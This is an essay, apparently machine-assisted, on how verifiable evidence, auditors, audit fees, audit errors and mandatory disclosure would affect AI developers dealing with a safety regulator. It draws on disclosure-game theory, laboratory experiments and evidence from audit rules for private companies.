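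Such a rule works only if someone can check the safety level at both stages, so here verifiability raises the developer's payoff by a third. But the developer does even better under the weak rule that applies only to specialists, and might lobby for that instead. If customers didn't pay for safety, the developer would gain nothing from the stricter rule.

### Do regulators ask for what a firm can bear?

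The take-it-or-leave-it example assumes that a regulator will use financial information against the firm that supplies it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does use such information to set pollution penalties, and has built software to do so. According to EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models*, one program, BEN, calculates how much a violator gained by delaying or avoiding spending on pollution control. Another, ABEL, uses three to five years of tax returns to assess whether a company can afford a penalty, a clean-up or the cost of complying.

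EPA's use of BEN comes closest to what the regulator does in the example. EPA's *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* (2005) states the agency's policy that a penalty should at least take back what the violator gained. That minimum is like a demand equal to *v*, except that *v* here is the profit from breaking a rule rather than the value of the whole business.

Ability to pay mostly works in the firm's favour. EPA's *Guidance on Evaluating a Violator's Ability to Pay a Civil Penalty* (2015) deals with firms that say they can't afford all or part of a penalty. A firm with little money has a reason to disclose its finances, much as a developer with a low *v* has a reason to prove that *v* is low. A richer firm can decline to disclose its finances, but that may not conceal much, because older EPA guidance lets staff assess them from other sources, such as business information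 services. A developer with publicly traded shares would be able to conceal even less.

These penalties are for past violations, though, while a safety regulator would be setting conditions for a future release. The EPA's practice shows that a regulator can estimate what a firm gained and what it can afford, and will lower a penalty if the firm proves it can't pay. That practice is much weaker evidence that a regulator would impose stricter safety conditions on a developer just because the developer could afford them. A large customer negotiating a price has a more obvious reason to demand more from a developer that can afford it.

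## What an auditor in the middle changes

In most of the examples so far, a developer can prove its claims exactly and for free, and only the regulator sees the proof. A real auditor charges a fee and sometimes gets the answer wrong, and the developer's competitors may see the audit report.

### An auditor with no competitors

Suppose a model's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the developer knows it, and the developer's reward equals the regulator's estimate of it. If nobody can prove anything, every developer gets 1/2. Now suppose a single auditor sells certificates for just under 1/2 each, and a certificate shows only that a model isn't among the very worst. The regulator can see who has one and assumes that any model without one has a quality close to 0, so almost every developer buys one. Because almost everyone has a certificate, the regulator's estimate for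 certified models is still about 1/2, and developers keep almost nothing after paying the fee.

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found that a monopoly auditor may do best to reveal only whether quality is above some minimum standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the surplus. A developer with a model of quality 0.9 must then either buy a certificate that can't show its model is better than other certified models, or go without one and have the regulator treat the model as one of the worst.

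Lizzeri also showed that competition between auditors can lead them to reveal everything. If competition also pushed the fee down to zero, the developer's average payoff in this example would return to 1/2. With yes-or-no approval, the payoff might not recover fully, because full disclosure removes the vagueness that got the weakest developers approved. In the earlier example with three types of developer and the bar at 0.45, the average payoff is 1 with no auditor, close to 0 with a monopoly auditor selling empty certificates, and 2/3 with free audits that reveal everything.

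Most developers know something about their models but not everything. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) finds that when a seller is partly informed in this way, a monopoly auditor gets it to reveal all it knows but tests less than would be socially useful, even if testing is free. The auditor can get sellers to reveal what they know without examining the product, by selling the same empty certificate at many prices. More confident sellers choose more expensive certificates, so buyers can infer a seller's confidence from the price. Testing is less attractive to the auditor because a seller with a good product expects to do well on any informative test, including a cheap one meant for weaker sellers. The auditor has to offer that seller a discount to keep it from choosing the cheap test.

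### Why a developer can't just decline

A developer that knew no more than the regulator could ignore Lizzeri's auditor and keep its payoff of 1/2, because in that model everyone can see who bought an audit. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) shows that the auditor regains its power if the regulator can't see who bought one.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the auditor runs an exact test for free but charges 0.49 to publish the result. If the regulator believed that silent developers had skipped the test, it would give them 1/2. A developer could then secretly take the test and, if it passed, publish the result and keep 0.51 after the fee. The regulator therefore has to assume that a silent developer failed, and gives it 0. The developer takes the test even though it would be better off if no test were offered, and its average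 payoff falls from 1/2 to about 1/4. If the fee were above 1/2, a developer that the regulator believed to be untested would do better to stay silent, and the auditor might sell nothing.

The auditor can make more money with a less accurate test. Suppose it adds a middle score, which it gives to a third of safe models and a ninth of unsafe ones. A model with that score is safe with probability 3/4, which is high enough to be worth publishing, so more developers pay. If the auditor gave the middle score too often, developers who got it could all hide it, and not publishing a score would no longer be such a bad sign.

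| Test on offer | What the auditor can be sure of collecting | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| Exact | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With a middle score | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| The auditor's best test, with a continuous range of scores | 0.32 | 0.18 |

According to *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026), an auditor that charges only for testing can earn more by splitting its report. The paper's example is about land, but it also works for an AI model with two safeguards, each independently sound with probability 1/2. If one sound safeguard is enough, the model is safe with probability 3/4. The auditor can guarantee itself at most 3/16 by selling a single exact report. It can get 1/4 by selling a report on each safeguard for 1/8, because whichever reports the regulator expects, one more is always worth buying. This doesn't work if the model is safe only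 when both safeguards are sound, since a good report on one would make the regulator suspect a bad report on the other. A safety case that fails if the model crosses any one of several red lines is closer to the example where both safeguards must be sound.

A regulator could respond by controlling fees. *The Irrelevance of Fee Structures for Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2024) shows that restricting the form of the fee doesn't reduce a certifier's profit, because the certifier can adjust what its certificates reveal. An earlier version, *On the (ir)relevance of fee structures in certification* (2022), adds that such restrictions change how much the market learns but not who gets the money. Capping the amount is different, because if the auditor in the table could charge no more than 0.1 in total, the developer would keep at least 0.4.

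The regulator could also choose the test without regulating the fee. Asseyer and Weksler (2024) find in *Certification Design with Common Values* that a regulator who wants the market to learn as much as possible should pick a less precise test than the auditor would. Auditors price very precise tests so high that only some sellers buy them. About half of US municipal bonds have a credit rating, on a scale of around twenty steps, while the much cruder Energy Star label covers 96% of the US dishwasher market.

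### When proof is expensive

Even an auditor that makes no profit has costs to cover, and the developer has to assign its own staff to the audit. Verrecchia (1983) studied a manager who knows the firm's value and can reveal it only at a fixed cost. In the uniform example, suppose proof costs 0.1. A developer with quality at the cutoff *t* gets *t* − 0.1 if it proves its quality and *t*/2 if it stays silent along with every developer below it. These payoffs are equal when *t* is 0.2.

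| Cost of proof | Share that stay silent | Reward for silence | Average payoff, voluntary proof | Average payoff, compulsory proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

When proof costs money, a silent developer is no longer necessarily the worst one. If proof costs 0.25, a silent developer could have any quality up to 0.5. When proof is voluntary, moderate costs like this hurt developers most, because half of them still pay. Once proof costs 0.5, nobody buys it, and developers are as well off as they would be if nothing could be proved. A mandate makes every developer pay, so its harm keeps growing with the cost.

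These losses arise because the reward is proportional to the regulator's estimate. If proof wins approval the developer would not otherwise get, it can easily be worth its cost. In the three-type example with the bar at 0.6, a proof cost of 0.1 lowers the average payoff under voluntary proof from 2/3 to 0.6, compared with 0 if nobody can prove anything.

Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, recounts Verrecchia's later result that the cutoff falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms the firm more.

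The regulator may not know what proof would cost a particular developer, since one might have to reveal trade secrets to the auditor while another has nothing to protect. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats the cost as random and known only to the discloser. Verrecchia's model is the special case where everyone has the same cost. Dye's model, in which some developers have no result to show, is the case where the cost is either zero or infinite.

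Suppose that proof costs half of developers nothing and the other half 0.4. Silence is then worth 0.28. Developers with free proof stay silent if their results are below 0.28, and those with expensive proof stay silent if theirs are below 0.68. If every developer instead paid the average cost of 0.2, silence would be worth only 0.20. Uncertainty about costs makes silence worth more because some silent developers have good models but would expose valuable secrets by proving it. It also leads developers with free proof to show results as poor as 0.3, which none would do if everyone paid 0.2. Bertomeu and colleagues see this pattern in company managers' earnings forecasts, which include far more bad news than a single fixed cost would allow.

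### What a pass is worth

Now suppose audits are free and compulsory but sometimes wrong. Half of all models are safe, and the regulator approves a model if it is at least 75% sure the model is safe. If the auditor fails 10% of safe models and passes 20% of unsafe ones, 45% of all models are safe and pass, and 10% are unsafe and pass. A model that passes is therefore safe with probability 45/55, or 82%.

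| Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that fail | Share of models that pass | Chance that a passing model is safe | Developer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 10% | 47.5% | 95% | 0.475 |
| 20% | 10% | 55% | 82% | 0.55 |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 75% | 0.60 |
| 40% | 10% | 65% | 69% | 0 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 75% | 0.40 |

False passes raise the developer's payoff until they become so common that a pass no longer convinces the regulator, and then the payoff falls to zero. False fails only lower it. The less trusted a developer is, the lower its auditor's false-pass rate must be. If only one in five of a developer's models is safe, a pass from the auditor with the 20% false-pass rate leaves the regulator just 53% sure that the model is safe. That developer needs the auditor with the 5% rate, whose pass makes the regulator 82% sure.

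A pass is also worth less if the developer can hide a failed audit and try again. Suppose the developer can go to three auditors whose errors are independent, each with a 20% false-pass rate and a 10% false-fail rate. An unsafe model then gets at least one pass 49% of the time, and a safe one almost always does. If the regulator sees only one pass and suspects the developer got it this way, its confidence that the model is safe drops from 82% to 67%, and it refuses.

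Errors have a different effect when a developer knows its quality and decides whether to pay for an audit. They can lead more developers to pay. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* assumes that quality follows a bell curve and that the published result contains a random error. Suppose the fee and the typical error both equal one standard deviation of quality. In the only equilibrium, every developer pays, however bad its model. If the audit were exact, only about 32% would pay at the same fee.

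Weak developers buy the inaccurate audit because the regulator attributes a bad score partly to bad luck but assumes the worst of any developer that stays silent. The regulator's estimates are right on average, so developers as a group gain nothing from the audits, and the error roughly triples what they spend. At higher fees there are two equilibria, and in the one with more disclosure, raising the fee makes more developers pay it. A monopoly auditor can therefore gain from being inaccurate. Even in the equilibrium that is cheapest for developers, its profit rises with the size of the error once the error passes about 0.37 standard deviations, up to a limit of about 1.6. Stricter accuracy rules could lower the fee and still lead fewer developers to buy audits.

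### Warnings that help a rival

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement warned defenders, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model that could find such vulnerabilities. Ding models this problem with a lab that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and a rival that decides whether to speed up its own research.

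In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with such evidence are technically advanced. Speeding up lowers the rival's payoff by 6, including the extra risk of an accident, and raises it by 10 if the other laboratory is advanced and by nothing otherwise. Speeding up is therefore worthwhile if at least 60% of the laboratories that issue warnings are advanced. Issuing a warning raises a laboratory's payoff by 4, mostly because of an outside reward, and lowers it by anything from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3, because it has a valuable lead, and any other laboratory loses 1.

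If the rival never sped up after a warning, advanced laboratories and others would warn equally often. Advanced laboratories would then issue 70% of warnings, and the rival would want to speed up. If it always sped up, so many advanced laboratories would keep quiet that their share of warnings would fall to 44%, and the rival would do better not to speed up. In the only equilibrium with any warnings, the rival speeds up after 61% of them. Advanced laboratories warn 18% of the time and others 28%, so exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories.

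Raising the reward for warnings leads to more of them but also makes the rival react more often. If the reward is 7 instead of 4, the rival speeds up every time, and warnings raise the overall chance of an accident instead of lowering it. With no outside reward, voluntary warnings always lower that chance in the model, because a laboratory that is also exposed to the accident won't issue a warning that does more harm than good.

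Ding then adds a confidential channel that the rival can't see. This channel reaches fewer defenders, so a report through it is worth 3.75. The payoffs below, calculated from Ding's numbers, are the average gain to a laboratory with evidence of danger from being able to report it.

| | Public warnings only | Public and confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 8% |
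| Advanced laboratories that report | 18% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report | 28% | 33% |
| Average gain, advanced laboratory | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average gain, other laboratory | 0.48 | 0.64 |

An advanced laboratory gives up only 0.25 by reporting confidentially, so it will not warn publicly if it expects to lose more than that to the rival's reaction. If the rival reacted more than 8% of the time, every advanced laboratory would switch to the confidential channel, and none of those still warning publicly would be worth chasing. Other laboratories also gain, although none of them uses the channel. The reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

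A duty to publish would be much worse for the laboratory, because the rival would know that 70% of warnings came from advanced laboratories and would speed up whenever one was published.

The model assumes that the channel doesn't leak and that the rival has a real chance to catch up. News of progress might discourage a rival that saw no such chance, which would give advanced laboratories more reason to disclose it. The evidence that rivals react is thin. Ding notes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, though OpenAI did report starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

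### Who pays, and who sees the findings

*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) argues that the seller should pay a for-profit auditor, though it might seem fairer for the regulator or the customer to pay. When a seller could have bought a certificate and didn't, buyers learn something about the product. When buyers pay, they learn nothing unless they order an inspection, and they order more inspections when they are unsure, so the auditor sets its price to keep them as unsure as possible. Buyer-paid certification can still be better for society if a subsidy brings the price below cost. The paper also assumes that the auditor is honest whoever pays it, which is a strong assumption for an auditor that depends on the developer for repeat business.

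Whether the auditor can charge a monopoly price matters more to the developer. Public funding or a cap on fees would protect the developer from the losses in the first table. A levy on all developers that covered only the cost of audits would probably be cheaper for them than a private monopoly, but a developer that the regulator would have approved anyway still has no reason to want either.

The developer also has reason to let the regulator see every audit it commissions, including the ones it fails. A developer could then prove that it had never been tested, or that it had passed on the first attempt. The developer has equally good reason to keep the details from competitors. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) note in *Coarse Grades* that certifiers that award pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. An AI auditor could do the same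 while sending the full results to the regulator. If the regulator can set conditions on the model's release, any estimates of what the model will earn are best left out of the results it receives. The regulator should be wary of asking only for a list of audits, because developers it already trusts might then stop commissioning them.

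## Laboratory experiments on disclosure and verification

The models so far assume that regulators draw the right conclusions from both the evidence they see and the evidence they don't. Economists have tested this assumption by paying students to play these games, with a "sender" in the developer's role and a "receiver" in the regulator's. In the experiments that allow a comparison, verifiable claims changed senders' earnings by much less than theory predicts, largely because receivers without evidence didn't behave as predicted.

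### Two claims and one check

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, studied a case much like that of a regulator who has time to check only one of a developer's two safeguards. They recruited 540 students at the University of Nottingham. Each sender received two cards, each equally likely to show any number from 1 to 9, and reported both numbers to the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then accepted or rejected the hand. The sender earned a point, worth 50 pence, whenever the receiver accepted. The receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one.

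In some sessions the receiver had only the sender's claim to rely on. In others the receiver also saw one of the two cards, and either the receiver or the sender chose which one.

In half of the treatments, a hand was good if its cards added up to at least 11, and in the rest the threshold was 9. With the higher threshold, only 44% of hands are good, so a receiver without evidence should reject everyone. With the lower one, 65% are good, so the receiver should accept everyone. The higher threshold therefore corresponds to a developer that the regulator distrusts, and the lower one to a developer that it already trusts.

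The game has several equilibria when evidence is available. In those that are best for the receiver, the receiver accepts every hand that contains a card of at least 7 (or at least 6 with the lower threshold). The table compares the sender's average points per round in those equilibria with what senders actually earned.

| What the receiver sees | Most hands bad: predicted | Most hands bad: measured | Most hands good: predicted | Most hands good: measured |
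|---|---|---|---|---|
| No card | 0 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.71 |
| A card the receiver chooses | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| A card the sender chooses | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Evidence was predicted to raise a distrusted sender's earnings by 0.56 and lower a trusted sender's by 0.31. It raised the distrusted sender's earnings by only about 0.1, and the drop in the trusted sender's earnings was too small to distinguish from chance. The predictions were nearly right for play with evidence but far off for play without it, because receivers accepted many hands on the sender's word when most hands were bad and rejected many when most were good.

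A developer that the regulator distrusts may therefore gain less from verifiability than the models predict, since it can already win some approvals just by asking. A trusted developer may also lose less, because its approval without verifiability is less certain than the models predict.

Whether the sender or the receiver chose the card to reveal made no significant difference to either side's earnings. Senders showed their higher card 96% of the time when the threshold was 11. Receivers who could choose checked the higher claim only 65% of the time, apparently to keep senders guessing. They found a false claim in 30% of checks and nearly always rejected the hand when they did. Receivers who saw the sender's choice of card were more cautious about any given number, but still not cautious enough. When the sender claimed a good hand and truthfully showed a 6, these receivers accepted more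 than 40% of the time, although they would have earned more by rejecting.

### When the sender can publish a plan

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) report the experiment most relevant to the value of verifiability. They vary both whether claims are verifiable and how far the sender can commit to a reporting plan.

A computer draws a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. The receiver guesses the colour and wins $2 if correct. The sender wins $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. A red ball is like a safe model, and a guess of red is like approval. Before the draw, the sender publishes a plan that sets how often it will send each message for each colour. It then learns the colour and can secretly change the plan. Depending on the session, the published plan determines the message 20%, 80% or 100% of the time, and the secret revision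 determines it otherwise. When claims are verifiable, the software stops the sender from naming the wrong colour but allows a neutral message, which amounts to silence.

Fréchette and colleagues ran this experiment with 384 students at New York University. Each student played 25 rounds, and the analysis uses the last ten. The next table gives the sender's predicted earnings per round, calculated from the equilibrium strategies.

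| Chance that the published plan applies | Unverifiable claims | Verifiable claims |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | $0.67 |
| 80% | $1.33 | $1.20 |
| 100% | $1.33 | $1.33 |

With little commitment, an unverifiable claim of "red" is worthless, while a sender who can prove it gets approval every time the ball is red. With full commitment, the best plan is similar to the lenient test described earlier. It gets approval for every red ball and half of the blue ones, and does not require verifiable claims. At 80% commitment, verifiability slightly lowers the sender's payoff. A sender who has a red ball and can revise the plan will prove the colour, so fewer of the silent cases are red and silence is less persuasive.

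Fréchette and colleagues measured how much senders told receivers by calculating the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. The correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they always reveal the colour.

| Chance that the published plan applies | Unverifiable: predicted | Unverifiable: measured | Verifiable: predicted | Verifiable: measured |
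|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The last row is the most surprising because verifiability should have made no difference there, but it more than doubled the correlation. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blind" senders, who write their published plan as if it didn't bind them. In the sessions with 80% commitment, about 30% of strategies fit this description when claims were unverifiable and 33% when they were verifiable.

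This mistake costs a sender much more when claims are unverifiable. A commitment-blind sender says "red" whatever the colour, so a rational receiver ignores the message and the sender earns nothing. If claims are verifiable, the same sender proves the ball is red whenever it is, and earns $0.67, half of what a skilled sender could expect under full commitment. A developer that is bad at designing a credible testing plan would likewise benefit from being able to prove its results.

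### How much senders actually earned

Fréchette and colleagues mostly report how much information senders conveyed and not how much they earned. Some of their other figures allow rough estimates.

One comes from an extra treatment with 72 students, fully binding plans and unverifiable claims. Here receivers needed to be 75% sure of red before guessing it, and senders got $3 each time they did. The predicted payoff was $1.33 a round. Senders went home with $23 on average, including a $10 fee for showing up, which works out at about $0.52 a round over 25 rounds. A sender who could prove the colour, and did so whenever the ball was red, would have made $1 a round if receivers believed the proof. (No students played a verifiable version of this treatment.)

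Some senders did badly because their plans were not informative enough. About a quarter of the plans would have worked if receivers had needed to be only 50% sure, but fell short of the higher bar. Receivers could also be hard to persuade. In a simplified treatment described by Fréchette and colleagues, with 70 students and a bar of 50%, receivers guessed red only 57% of the time when the evidence met the bar and 11% of the time when it did not.

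A plan that only just convinces a rational regulator therefore fails quite often with real people. Fréchette and colleagues estimated which plan would have earned senders the most, and under both rules it was more informative than the theoretical optimum. The commitment payoffs calculated in earlier sections assume that the regulator approves as soon as its belief reaches the threshold, so they are probably too high.

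A second estimate comes from the sessions with 20% commitment, where theory predicts that verifiability raises the sender's earnings from nothing to $0.67 a round. When senders had published nearly truthful plans but could make unverifiable claims, receivers guessed red 26% of the time, which earns the sender $0.52 a round. These senders may not be typical, but receivers in this treatment reacted only weakly to the published plans. When claims were verifiable and the ball was red, senders who could revise their message proved it was red 92% of the time. If receivers guessed red whenever they saw proof and never otherwise, senders would earn $0.61 a round. So the gain from verifiability may have been closer to $0.10 than to the predicted $0.67, much as in the card experiment.

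Some receivers in these sessions were too trusting. In the treatment with 20% commitment and unverifiable claims, every receiver whose guesses did not fit the rational benchmark was too quick to guess red.

### When receivers trust silence too much

A sender with bad news can stay silent instead of making a false claim if receivers don't judge silence too harshly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game where the sender decides whether to disclose private information. Unraveling should lead every sender to disclose, except those with the worst news.

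Jin and colleagues found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. The researchers also asked both sides what they expected. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. This suggests that many senders concealed bad news because they correctly expected receivers not to be sceptical enough.

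In the earlier uniform example, where 75% of developers had a test result, a rational regulator rated silent developers at 1/3. If an under-sceptical regulator rates them at 0.40 instead, more developers hide their results, and they lose more when the law makes them report.

| | Silence earns 1/3 | Silence earns 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of developers hiding a result | 25% | 30% |
| Average loss to those developers from a mandate | 0.17 | 0.20 |
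| Gain to each untested developer from a mandate | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Change in the average payoff of all developers | 0 | −0.035 |

When a regulator is not sceptical enough, developers that conceal information gain partly from the regulator's mistake, not only at the expense of untested developers. A mandate corrects the mistake, so developers as a group lose.

The effect can be much larger when approval is all or nothing. In the earlier example, with the bar at 0.40, a rational regulator refused silent developers, and a mandate raised the average payoff from 0.45 to 0.70. A regulator that overvalues silence by 0.07, putting it at 0.40, approves all silent developers. The average payoff is then 1 without the mandate, so the mandate lowers it by 0.30 instead of raising it by 0.25.

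Experience seems to reduce the error. Burdea and colleagues cite several experiments in which repetition and feedback brought behaviour closer to full disclosure. In a laboratory, the receiver may learn after every round what the sender hid. A safety regulator reviews few models and may never discover what a developer left out, so it would probably learn more slowly.

Competition between senders may also make receivers less careful. Burdea and colleagues describe an experiment by Penczynski and Zhang (2018) in which receivers couldn't be sure what evidence a sender had. Receivers who chose among four competing senders were less sceptical than those who faced only one, possibly because choosing a sender gave them an illusion of control. A customer comparing safety reports from several AI companies might make the same mistake.

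Receivers may also avoid scepticism when it leads to an unpleasant conclusion. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2024) compared disclosures about neutral facts with disclosures that mattered to the receiver's self-image. Receivers were less sceptical than with neutral facts when a sceptical reading would have made them think worse of themselves, but no more sceptical when it would have flattered them. A government that has staked its economic plans on a company's new model could similarly be reluctant to read a gap in the safety case as bad news, which would favour the developer as long as disclosure stays voluntary.

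### When receivers announce rewards in advance

According to Hart and colleagues' theorem, committing to a schedule of rewards in advance shouldn't change the outcome of an evidence game. Osun and Ozbay tested this in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, using games in which one player had evidence about the quality of their work and a second player set the first player's pay. In some games, the second player had to commit in advance to a payment for each piece of evidence the first player might present, and for presenting none.

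In the experiment, commitment made payments more accurate and also raised the first player's overall reward.

Osun and Ozbay explain this with lying aversion. Some people share bad evidence even when they would earn more by hiding it, and a player who can commit to a schedule can take advantage of this. In the 30-60-90 example, suppose that developers with a bad result would give up as much as 12 points to avoid hiding it. Without commitment, they earn 30 if they admit the result and 50 if they stay silent. They hide it because the 20-point gap is more than they would give up. A regulator that can commit does best by offering 42 for a reported bad result and 54 for silence. The gap is then only 12 points, so developers report bad results, and the regulator's average squared error falls from 150 to 54.

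Developers' average reward stays at 60 in this calculation. This simple form of lying aversion can therefore explain the better accuracy but not the higher rewards in the experiment. Those must have another cause, such as players who couldn't commit paying too little.

This gives a regulator some reason to publish lenient terms for developers that report their own bad results. That reason depends on whether companies dislike concealment as much as individuals do. The engineer who ran a test might feel uncomfortable about leaving something out, but a large company's lawyers may not.

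### From students to regulators

The stakes in these games were small. Participants earned an average of about £13 per session in the card experiment and about $37 in the main urn experiment. A regulator who approves a dangerous model could lose their job, which should make them more careful than a student guessing the colour of a ball. Fear of blame might also make them refuse models that deserve approval.

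The students also had a much easier problem, because they knew how many balls were in the urn and how likely each card was. Nobody knows what share of new AI models is unsafe, or how often a developer that tests for a danger will find it, so even a regulator that wants to be sceptical can't easily work out how sceptical to be.

The software in the card and urn experiments guaranteed perfect proof, so there was no auditor who could make an error, charge a fee or worry about losing a client. Burdea and colleagues mention an experiment on costly disclosure by Benndorf and colleagues (2015), in which students followed the theory more closely when it predicted they would conceal than when it predicted they would reveal. If developers behave the same way, fewer of them will pay for audits than the theory predicts.

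In most of these games, every sender also wants the receiver to think as well of it as possible. *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* (Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, 2018) varied which types of sender gain by being mistaken for which others. These incentives are closer to those of an AI company that wants the regulator to think its model is harmless and investors to think it is powerful. Burdea and colleagues note that only some of the experiment's treatments had an equilibrium in which senders reveal everything.

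In the card and urn games, the computer gave senders their information at no cost. Senders couldn't decide how hard to look for bad news, so these experiments don't show whether a duty to report would stop developers from testing.

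## Audits and mandatory disclosure in other industries

Governments have changed the rules on audits and disclosure often enough for economists to study the effects on real companies. The main difficulty is selection. Well-run companies are more likely to volunteer for an audit, so if audited companies do better, the audit may not be the reason.

### When an audit becomes a choice

Britain began to exempt small private companies from compulsory audits in 1994, at first only those with a turnover of up to £90,000. By 2004 the limit had risen to £5.6 million. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, used this change to study how choosing an audit affects a company's credit rating. They focused on companies that were audited both before and after audits became voluntary. Lenders got the same assurance as before, but these companies could now show for the first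 time that they wanted an audit. Their credit ratings rose, while the ratings of companies that dropped the audit fell.

Making audits compulsory can deprive lenders of the information they would get from seeing which companies choose one. Suppose half of companies would choose an audit and deserve a rating of 70, the other half would refuse one and deserve 50, and auditors find nothing wrong with any of them. If the law requires every company to have an audit, lenders can't tell the two groups apart and rate them all at 60. If audits are voluntary, lenders rate the willing companies at 70 and the reluctant ones at 50. Compulsory audits therefore raise the reluctant companies' ratings by 10 points and lower the willing companies' ratings by 10. The average rating is 60 under both rules, as in the 30-60-90 example, but companies that drop the audit when it becomes voluntary also save the fee.

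In most of the models discussed earlier, a developer distinguishes itself through what the auditor finds. In this example the auditor finds the same thing in every case, so outsiders learn only from who was willing to pay for an audit. A law that forced every AI developer to accept outside reviewers would similarly stop some developers from standing out by volunteering for review. Those developers would lose little if the reviews were thorough enough to show which models are safer, and more if nearly every model passed.

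Lennox and Pittman's comparison depends on audits staying the same when they become voluntary, but they may change. In *What does voluntary auditing imply for small private firms' practices?*, the Stockholm School of Economics describes research suggesting that auditors become less independent, because a client that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can now leave without hiring another one. The researchers link this to more tax avoidance among companies that keep the audit. If audits did get weaker in Britain, the companies that kept them were upgraded despite this, and the signal raised their ratings by more than the upgrades suggest. The downgrades are harder to interpret, because a company that drops its audit both sends a bad signal and stops having its accounts checked.

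Choosing to be audited also seems to affect what companies can do. In another natural experiment, Kausar, Shroff and White (2016), in *Real effects of the audit choice*, found that companies borrowed more, invested more and performed better after lenders and investors could see that they had chosen an audit. The effects were stronger for companies that were short of finance and weaker for those with other ways to win investors' trust. By analogy, a new, little-known AI company would gain more from volunteering for a safety audit than a famous one that raises money easily.

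None of these companies could cause a catastrophe, and the people who relied on their accounts could protect themselves. A lender unsure about an unaudited company can charge it more interest or refuse the loan, but the public can't charge an AI developer for the extra risk of an unaudited model. A regulator might therefore want to require audits to learn about the models of developers that wouldn't volunteer for one, even if this made it harder to recognise the developers that would.

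### What lenders pay for

The United States doesn't require private companies to have audits, and most don't have them. Minnis (2010), in *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, studied about 26,000 sets of annual accounts from such companies, roughly a quarter of them audited. Minnis estimates that an audit lowered a company's interest rate by 0.64 percentage points on average. The average company had about $3.6 million of debt, so this would save it about $23,000 a year, or 6% of its profit before tax. The auditor's fee would come out of that saving. With the same reduction in its interest rate, a company with only $500,000 of debt would save $3,200, which may be why so many companies didn't have an audit.

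Selection is a serious problem here because the audited companies were nearly three times as large as the others. Minnis deals with it by using differences between states in accountant licensing rules and business tax complexity. These affect how many companies in a state have audits, but they shouldn't directly affect what a particular company pays for a loan. If that assumption holds, the 0.64-point discount comes from having an audit, not from being the kind of company that has one. Even so, lenders could see that the audit was voluntary, so some of the discount may be a reward for choosing it.

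Other results suggest that lenders valued the checking itself. Interest rates followed a company's financial ratios more closely when an auditor had checked them. Audited profits also predicted the next year's cash flow better, mainly because they contained better estimates of income and costs that hadn't yet turned into cash. Both this advantage and the saving on interest were concentrated in smaller companies, which probably have less accounting expertise of their own. The published article, Minnis (2011), again finds that audited companies borrow at lower rates and that lenders rely more on audited figures.

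Estimates of the interest rate discount for audited companies vary. Minnis cites a study of two banks' loan files that found a discount of 0.25 percentage points, a South Korean study that found 0.60, and a survey of small US companies that found none. Cassar points out in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* that lenders to private companies have other sources of information, which may limit what an auditor can add.

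An AI developer could expect a similar discount from an audit of its finances, but not necessarily from a safety audit. A lender mostly cares about being repaid, so it has a reason to reward evidence of safety only if an accident would ruin the borrower, for example through lawsuits or the loss of a licence. A leading developer also has plenty of its own expertise, unlike the small companies that gained most in Minnis's data. An outside auditor would be useful to it more for having less reason to skew the results than for adding expertise.

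### What companies buy when they have to

Companies that are forced by law to have audits may not get the same benefits as companies that choose them for those benefits. Breuer, Le and Vetter studied this in the European Union, where limited-liability companies must have an audit unless they are below certain size limits. Countries have set these limits differently and changed them over time. In a sample of German companies, being above the limits raised the probability of having an audit by 63 percentage points.

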